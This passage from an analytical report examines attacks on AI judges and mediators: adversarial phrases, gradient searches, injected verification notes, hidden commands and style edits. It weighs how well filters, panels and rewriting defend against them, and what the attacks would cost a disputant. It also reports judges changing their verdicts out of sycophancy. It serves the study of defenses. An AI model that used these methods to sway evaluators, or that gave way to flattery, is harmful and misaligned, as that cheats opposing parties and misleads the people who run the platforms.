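| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a model finds improbable | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | Does the same for each passage separately | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Model as detector | Asks a language model whether the text is an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenization | Breaks words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
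| Delimiters | Marks where the submission begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the operator's instructions after the submission | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning | Tells the judge to expect manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Adapted StruQ | Separates instructions from submissions with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

The defenses that stopped attacks also did a lot of damage to honest text, and the rest stopped almost nothing. The best compromise, using the model as a detector, still blocked a third of the honest texts. The three acceptance rates are exactly 13, 12 and 20 out of 30, which suggests a sample of about 30 texts, so the rates are rough. Some translations were into Yoruba, which probably has high perplexity for a model trained mostly on English. A perplexity filter on a mediation platform could likewise block an honest party who writes in imperfect English.

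### Why perplexity misses a good rewrite

A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Raina and colleagues measured perplexity as the average negative log-probability of a text's tokens, as in JudgeDeceiver's loss but without the exponential. If the average token in the contractor's statement has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 3.0 with natural logs. Four random dictionary words, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, have a perplexity of 11.5 on their own. Adding them to the end of a 20-token summary would raise the average from 3.0 to about 4.4, but adding them to a 400-token statement would raise it only to about 3.1, which is why some filters check each passage separately.

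Raina and colleagues tested the filter on equal numbers of clean texts and texts with a universal phrase attached, using the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. They call the filter fairly effective. Because the two groups were the same size, the false-alarm rate follows from the published precision and recall:

false alarms = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the four-word phrases, the filter caught 80% to 85% of the attacked texts but also flagged 23% to 44% of the clean ones. For one two-word phrase, it caught 99% of the attacked texts but flagged 85% of the clean ones, which is little better than flagging everything.

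These rates would be unworkable where cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements contain an attack phrase. At the best of these rates, the filter would catch 17 of them but also flag about 225 honest statements, so a human reader would have to check about 242 statements to find the 17.

A chatbot's rewrite easily passes a filter that flags improbable text, because a language model wrote it by choosing probable words. The contractor's own rough draft, with its typos and odd phrasing, is more likely to be flagged. Search programs can also favor probable strings, as JudgeDeceiver does with its third loss term.

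Detectors that check a text's meaning have a related problem. Yang, Hooi and colleagues ran a language-model detector from OpenAI on standard prompt injections and on answers that BITE had edited for style. It caught all of the injections and none of the BITE answers. The detector looks for instructions to the model, and cheerful or well-formatted text doesn't contain any.

A second model also checked whether the judge's written explanations focused too much on style. On AlpacaEval, it flagged about 80% of the explanations, whether or not BITE had edited the answer. On Arena-Hard, it flagged 6.4% of the explanations for unedited answers and 2.8% for edited ones, so the edited answers looked less suspicious.

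The next table gives the share of each kind of attack that detectors caught. The third and fourth rows come from *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025), which combined a perplexity check, a filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and a trained classifier.

| Attack | Detector | Caught | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-word universal phrase | Perplexity | 80–85% | 23–44% |
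| Standard prompt injections | Language model | 100% | Not reported |
| Plain injected command | Three checks combined | 82% | Not reported |
| Command improved by automated search | Three checks combined | 58% | Not reported |
| BITE's style edits | Language model | 0% | Not reported |
| BITE's style edits | Check of the judge's explanation | 3–80% | 6–81% |

The missing false-alarm rates matter because a detector can catch every attack by flagging everything. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-test of widely used injection detectors, dropped two of them because they flagged every harmless passage of software documentation.

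### Rewriting every submission

Yang, Hooi and colleagues largely removed BITE's advantage by having a model rewrite every answer to strip out its style before the judge saw it. On AlpacaEval, BITE's lead over the original answers shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4 on a nine-point scale, and on Arena-Hard it shrank from 2.4 to less than 0.1. The rewriting also lowered the scores of the original Arena-Hard answers by 0.6 points, but it barely changed those on AlpacaEval. The more usual correction, subtracting the estimated effect of length, headers and similar features from the score, barely helped.

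A mediation platform could restate both parties' accounts in the same neutral prose. The AAA's AI Arbitrator already summarizes submissions and lets the parties correct the summaries, though for other reasons. Restating the accounts would probably remove emojis, padding and a cheerful tone. It would be less likely to remove the contractor's choice of which facts to stress, and stressing evidence gained the most from AI reviewers. A careless restatement could also drop an "I think" that mattered.

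### Panels of judges

Several judges should be harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. Maloyan and Namiot draw on a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All," which asked for short essays that would make a group of AI judges disagree. The winning essay opened with a string of long, rare words. It then told the judge both to output a 0 and to give as its grade the result of a command that would print a 9. Some judges presumably followed one instruction and some the other. The contest rewarded disagreement, so it doesn't show that anyone could win over a whole panel, as a disputant would need to. The rare words may not have helped much, since in Maloyan and Namiot's own tests such words made a plain command less effective with all five models.

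Maloyan and Namiot then tested panels of judges that decided verdicts by majority and scores by median. They used their strongest attack, a search that adapts to the judge's replies, and counted it as successful if it changed a verdict or moved a score by at least two points. It succeeded 47.6% of the time against three judges with the same architecture. Against judges with different architectures, it succeeded 39.4% of the time with a panel of three, 26.8% with five and 19.3% with seven. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* gives the same rates for the mixed panels, with error margins about twice as wide, and suggests that mixed panels do better because models with different architectures make less similar mistakes.

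Independent voting can't fully explain why the panels were harder to fool. If an attack fools each judge 30% of the time, independently, it fools a majority of three judges 21.6% of the time and a majority of seven 12.6%. But if it fools each judge 60% of the time, those figures rise to 64.8% and 71.0%. The adaptive search succeeded against the five individual models 59% of the time on average, so independent voting should have made the panels slightly easier to fool. The rule that at least 60% of the panel must agree may explain some of the drop, and so may a search tuned to one member that works less well on the others. Maloyan and Namiot tested only five models individually, so a seven-member panel must have repeated some or included others. It is believable that panels are harder to fool, but an operator shouldn't count on the 19.3% figure.

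A panel also doesn't correct preferences that its members share. All five of BITE's judges rewarded length and italics, so their majority would too. Panels are more useful against isolated failures. For instance, taking the median would have canceled out the full marks that one of three judges gave an empty proof.

### Do newer models resist better?

The best recent judges resist injected instructions very well. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, added a note to the wrong answer in 300 pairs, saying that someone had checked the answer against the solution and that it should win. The judges' own instructions told them to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts from Claude Haiku 5.5 and from GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 1.1% from GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.4% from Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku's accuracy even rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because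 the note made the wrong answer look suspicious.

The same note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a new, small open model. Across 14 fast decision models, including Jev, the rate ranged from zero to 49.0%, and Jev's was 23.3%. Ordinary injected commands never changed a correct answer from Jev in the *FlipJev* tests, so a false claim of verification may work on it when a command doesn't. Newer releases aren't always more resistant. Google's smaller models showed no improvement over almost a year in the peer-review tests by Li, Xiong and colleagues. *INFUSE* (2026) hides instructions in material that AI agents read while working. Its attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

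Changes of presentation are a different matter. Subramanian also tested the same four judges on sets of answer pairs in which one answer had changed in style or gained a citation:

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| False note to the evaluator (correct verdicts only) | 0.4–2.3% |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 1–6% |
| Fake citation | About 30% |
| Better answer rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone | 58–91% |

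Opus 5.5 reasoned before answering but did no better than the others on fake citations. Two models checked the tone rewrites and found that most had kept the original substance. Excluding the rest hardly changed the results.

The rows aren't quite comparable. The note was meant to make a bad answer win, whereas the angry tone made a good answer lose, and a judge might reasonably mark down a chatbot for sounding furious. A fake citation is also an invented fact, which a disputant may not add. The angry-tone result still matters for the homeowner, whose first draft about a three-week delay may well be angry. Taking the anger out changes no facts and, if these results carry over, could help more than any addition.

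Persuasive wording had a smaller effect in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026), which had 22 AI adjudicators referee a role-playing game. Players described their actions persuasively to get the referee to skip a dice roll that the rules required. This worked 9.3% of the time on average, 7.2% with GPT-5.5 and 3.1% with Claude Sonnet 5. The newest models did better than their predecessors, but not every release had been an improvement. The referees had an explicit rule for when to roll, which is firmer guidance than a judge has when assessing uneven tiles.

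The two trends seem to differ, since the strongest models now ignore most injected instructions but still respond to tone and framing. The evidence on tone and framing is thinner, because nobody has tested the same honest rewrites on successive generations of one company's models. There are also exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which as a peer reviewer scored the average rewritten paper slightly below the original. Reasoning has clearly helped with one older weakness, sensitivity to the order of answers. In Subramanian's tests, swapping two answers changed 29.3% of Haiku's verdicts and 9.7% of those from GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but at most 2.6% from the two judges that reasoned first.

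## How cheaply could a disputant do this to an AI mediator?

Researchers have tuned text against graders, reviewers, shopping assistants and a simulated juror, but apparently never against an AI mediator, so the evidence on what a disputant could gain is indirect. It comes from experiments where models mediated disputes using untuned statements, and from others where models decided legal cases with briefs of varying quality. The cost is low and easier to estimate than the gain.

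### How a mediator differs from a grader

Unlike a grader, a mediator can ask questions, and either person can refuse the terms it proposes. A real mediator also usually handles a dispute only once, while a grader in a tuning experiment scores many versions of the same text.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI mediator in live conversations. People recruited online played a seller whose customer wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. GPT-4o always played the buyer, who believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey, while the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had also posted a bad review of the other, so they had to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies. Of the 164 sellers, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had an untrained human one and 59 had none.

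After each new message, a small model, GPT-5 mini, rated from 1 to 10 whether the mediator should step in. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message, which happened about seven times per conversation. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and it more often asked the parties to support their claims. About 53% of disputes with the AI mediator ended in a deal, against 46% with no mediator and 42% with a human one, but differences this small could be due to chance.

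In a conversation like this, an opening statement is only one message among many. The contractor can polish it in advance but can't rehearse answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. The contractor can still tune each answer by pasting the question into a chatbot and sending back the reply, but can't test many versions before the conversation moves on unless the platform allows plenty of time.

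Trade-offs can also let both parties gain. Suppose the contractor could re-lay the uneven tiles for $400, and the homeowner would value the repair at $1,500. If the contractor makes the repair and the homeowner pays $8,000, the contractor nets $7,600, and the homeowner in effect pays $6,500 after subtracting the value of the repair. Compared with a plain $7,000 settlement, the contractor gains $600 and the homeowner $500. Telling the mediator about the cheap repair would earn the contractor about as much as choosing the best of ten drafts in the earlier example ($554), and the homeowner would have no reason to resist it.

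The mediator in this experiment could see how each side had divided 100 points among the issues. Sellers had a reason to divide them honestly, because their bonus depended on winning what they had said they cared about. A real disputant has no such bonus. The contractor could pretend to care a great deal about an apology, then give it up in return for money. That would be lying rather than rewording, but no photo or contract could expose it. Hale and Gratch didn't test this tactic.

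### Simulated mediation and the cost of pushing hard

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built a simulator called AgentMediation, in which language models play both the mediator and the parties. They took 330 real civil disputes from a database run by China's Supreme People's Court. Each simulation has five stages:

1. The system presents the dispute.
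2. The parties state their positions.
3. The mediator receives a list of established facts and drafts a proposal.
4. The parties and the mediator bargain for up to five rounds.
5. The mediator issues a final proposal, which succeeds only if every party accepts it.

The third stage would weaken many attempts at tuning, since the mediator gets its facts from the case record. An online mediator for a tiling dispute has no such record, only the contract, some photos and two people's accounts.

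The researchers then gave the parties different conflict styles. The table shows how often mediation succeeded.

| Style | One party adopts it | All parties adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned style | 82% | 82% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

Their measures don't include the terms of the deals, so a competing party may have done better in the few disputes that settled. In the invoice dispute, better terms would not make up for the lower settlement rate. If the contractor expects $5,000 from going to court, as before, a $7,000 proposal that the homeowner accepts 82% of the time is worth $6,640 to the contractor. At a 29% acceptance rate, even a proposal for the full $10,000 is worth only $6,450. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the competing style, because a simulated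 competitor also turns down offers itself, while a contractor who writes an aggressive statement can still accept a good figure. But a chatbot told only to win may well write in this style, and a test that measures only the proposed figure would miss the lost settlements.

AgentMediation also found that its default model, DeepSeek-V3, cited only 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for each dispute, and 36% when it could consult a legal search tool. A disputant could therefore tune a statement honestly by naming the right contract clause or consumer law, which the mediator might otherwise miss.

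### Better briefs in hard legal cases

The best evidence on competing arguments comes from Suttle and Lillis (2026), *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so neither answer was clearly wrong. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, with instructions to stay faithful to the facts. Twenty judge set-ups then read the facts and one argument from each side, always written by different models, and named a winner.

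Because each advocate argued for either side at random, every advocate would win half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. For any pair of advocates, the researchers measured persuadability as:

|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the number of trials each advocate won, and n is the total number of trials. If one advocate wins 80 of 100 trials, the result is 0.30, the amount by which its win rate exceeds one half.

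Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. With about 100 trials per pair, chance alone would produce an average of about 54%, because the formula counts any imbalance as persuasion. The table shows the most lopsided pair for each of six judges, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, and how often the verdict changed in three other tests.

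| Judge | Better advocate won | Changed when the order of the sides was reversed | Changed after reading only the opposing argument | Changed when that argument came as a reply to its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
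| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

(The Gemini figures in the last three columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had withdrawn the earlier model.)

GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in most cases when the sides switched places, so its apparent resistance to persuasion is probably an inability to tell which argument was better. The large commercial models kept their verdicts much more reliably and still favored the better advocate about 70% of the time. A disputant's choice of chatbot could therefore matter in a close case.

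The last column is relevant to how a party responds to the mediator's proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rarely swayed by a one-sided argument when it hadn't yet given a verdict, but it changed its verdict more than half the time when the same argument came as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. If a platform used such a model and let each party reply privately to a draft proposal, the contractor might gain more from one good reply than from hours spent on the opening statement.

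Suttle and Lillis couldn't fully separate legal content from rhetoric, but they found signs that content matters. They gave an advocate a summary of the real lawyers' arguments and had it compete against itself without the summary. The informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, by margins that were mostly small. Rhetoric, or something else that lawyers don't look for, seems to matter too. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o the weakest advocate, but neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so they are an unreliable standard. Gemini 3 Pro favored the side that made fewer arguments, while the Qwen models favored the side that made more.

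Emotional appeals look less promising. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. GPT-5.4 wrote the statements, which were about 15 sentences long and asked for sympathy, justified the defendant's conduct or expressed remorse. Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, the statement made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models. The average effects were small, from 0.55 points more lenient with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher with Qwen3.

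Wu suggests that jurors may take an emotional plea as a sign of guilt. Another possible reason is that a defendant who explains an act usually admits to it. Similarly, the contractor's apology for the three-week delay could concede a point that the homeowner would otherwise have had to prove. But Wu compares making a statement with making none, so the comparison doesn't show what a better-worded statement would have achieved.

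In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a direct test for the problem. They alter descriptions of criminal cases. Some changes, such as a paraphrase or an emotional framing, should leave the judgment alone, while others, such as a change in the defendant's intent, should alter it. They report that current models often react to the irrelevant changes. An operator could run the same test on an invoice mediator by rewording the delay, which shouldn't change the figure, and then shortening it from three weeks to one, which should. The second half of the test needs care because their formula for it counts any change of judgment as a success, even one in the wrong direction.

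### How many attempts each method needs

Tuning takes anywhere from a single rewrite to millions of scorings, depending on the method. The table gives the counts for one text, except for the phrase and suffix searches, whose results work on many texts.

| Method | Judgments needed | What the party must be able to see | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI rewrite | None | Nothing | Pasting text into a chatbot |
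| Best of ten drafts | 10 | A proxy judge's figures | Repeating a prompt |
| BITE's style edits | 25 | Scores | Running published code |
| Adversarial repackaging | 27 reviews, plus up to 32 comparisons of reviews | Written reviews | Running an AI agent, or patience with a chatbot |
| Paraphrased abstracts | Up to 2,048 | Scores | Writing a short program |
| Text that wins without an answer | 3,840 for AlpacaEval | The template and token probabilities | Programming and knowledge of prompt formats |
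| Suffix for the fast model Jev | 2,000 for one document, 50,000 for a universal one | Probabilities | Programming |
| Gradient search (JudgeDeceiver) | Up to 600 steps, with many candidates each | The judge's weights | Machine-learning expertise and a powerful computer |
| Universal four-word phrase | About 3.2 million | A proxy judge's token probabilities | Programming and a powerful computer |

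The count for repackaging includes three reviews of the original paper and three for each of eight rounds, but not the agent's work in reading the reviews, planning and editing. Yang, Sha and colleagues say a major drawback of the paraphrasing attack is that it needs over two thousand calls per paper, and they present their own eight-round method as an alternative that needs fewer.

A party can skip the search by copying a phrase someone else has found or the forged template that won without answering any question, but either might fail on the platform's model. The methods in the top half of the table need no special access, because a party can test them on a chatbot instead of the mediator.

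Rewriting doesn't always need a strong model. When Yang, Hooi and colleagues replaced the small Gemini model that made BITE's edits with GPT-4.1 nano, the average gain rose from 2.69 to 2.87 on a nine-point scale. The choice of model seems to matter more when the task is to reframe evidence, since Claude Opus 4.8's positive rewrites of research papers gained about twice as much as GPT-5.5's.

### What it would cost for the invoice

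The contractor could run a simplified version of repackaging. In each of eight rounds, a chatbot reads the mediator prompt, the contract, the contractor's statement and an imagined statement from the homeowner, then proposes a figure with reasons. It does this three times, then rewrites the contractor's statement in response to the three proposals.

Say that each proposal takes 6,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and each rewrite takes 8,000 of input and 3,500 of output. The 24 proposals and eight rewrites then add up to 208,000 tokens in and 52,000 out. Providers charge more for output than for input, so with prices per million tokens the total is:

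cost = 0.208 × input price + 0.052 × output price

Because prices vary widely between models, the table uses three assumed price levels, from a cheap small model to an expensive one. It also includes a single rewrite and a search with 2,048 proposals for comparison.

| Assumed price per million tokens (input / output) | One rewrite | Eight rounds | 2,048 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 / $1 | $0.01 | $0.09 | $4.51 |
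| $1 / $5 | $0.03 | $0.47 | $22.53 |
| $5 / $25 | $0.13 | $2.34 | $112.64 |

Researchers have paid similar amounts. Laundering a whole research paper cost about $0.25, and Li, Zhang and colleagues spent about $1 per paper searching for a better abstract. A contractor who already has a chatbot subscription might pay nothing extra.

The price is also falling. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $2.34 job would cost about $0.18 a year from now, and the $113 search less than $9. The estimate applies to a fixed level of ability, so costs will fall more slowly for a party that always uses the newest model.

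Three proposals per version are too few to show small improvements. Suppose the chatbot's figure for the same statement varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $300. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² runs of each version, so the contractor would need 144 runs of each to detect a $100 improvement. At the highest price in the table, all 288 runs would cost about $16, which is several times the cost of the tuning but very little next to the invoice.

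The contractor's time is the larger expense. The contractor has to enter the documents, read the winning statement and check that it doesn't present a guess as fact. If that takes an hour, valued at $60, the total is about $62.

### How the cost compares with the gain

Choosing the best of ten drafts would gain the contractor about $462 if the proxy came from a different company than the mediator. This gain is nearly 200 times the $2.34 bill and more than seven times the total cost including the hour. If the gain stays at about 4.6% of the sum in dispute, it covers the total cost in any dispute over roughly $1,350. Below that, a single rewrite would make more sense than a search.

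The $462 expected gain assumes that an AI mediator's proposals vary by $600 between equally true drafts, which nobody has tested. If strong models respond mostly to the contract and the photos, the spread might be $60, and the expected gain would be $46. The tokens would still cost very little, but the gain would no longer be worth an hour of the contractor's time.

The homeowner's right to refuse reduces the gain further. A $7,000 proposal with a 90% chance of acceptance is worth $6,800 to the contractor, who expects $5,000 from court. Raising the proposal by $462 adds $416 to that value if the homeowner is just as likely to accept. If the chance of acceptance falls to 80%, the gain drops to $170, and below about 73% the contractor is better off with the $7,000 proposal. Under binding arbitration, the contractor would gain the full $462.

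### What limits the gain

The contractor gets no feedback from the real mediator while tuning the statement. A statement tuned against one model keeps only part of its advantage when a different model reads it. The contractor also sees only one real proposal, and can't tell what the plain draft would have led to. A platform that offered previews, as the AAA does with its simulator for arbitration, would remove much of this limit.

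A firm that brings many cases to the same platform could learn from the results, but only slowly. Suppose the share of its claim that the firm wins varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. By the same rule of thumb, the firm would need about 256 cases with each of two wordings to detect a five-point difference in the average award. An insurer or a large landlord might have that many cases, but the contractor and the homeowner would not. Yang, Hooi and colleagues imagine a similar risk in peer review, where an author could learn the biases of one AI reviewer that several conferences share.

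The homeowner can also contest the facts, and a mediator that asks for proof will sometimes find no evidence for a polished claim. These checks are weakest on points that neither side documented and on platforms where each side talks to the mediator in private.

The risk of being caught depends on the method. A contractor who used a chatbot for an honest rewrite could admit it without losing much. Courts have so far imposed sanctions for hidden commands. A mediator can't impose a fine, but a homeowner who finds white text in the quote can walk away. With the same figures as before, a $7,000 proposal with a 90% chance of acceptance is worth $1,800 more to the contractor than going straight to court. If a hidden line raised the proposal by $462 without changing the chance of acceptance, a discovery risk of about 19% would cancel out the benefit. The homeowner could also show the hidden line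 to the small claims judge, which might leave the contractor with less than the $5,000 expected from court.
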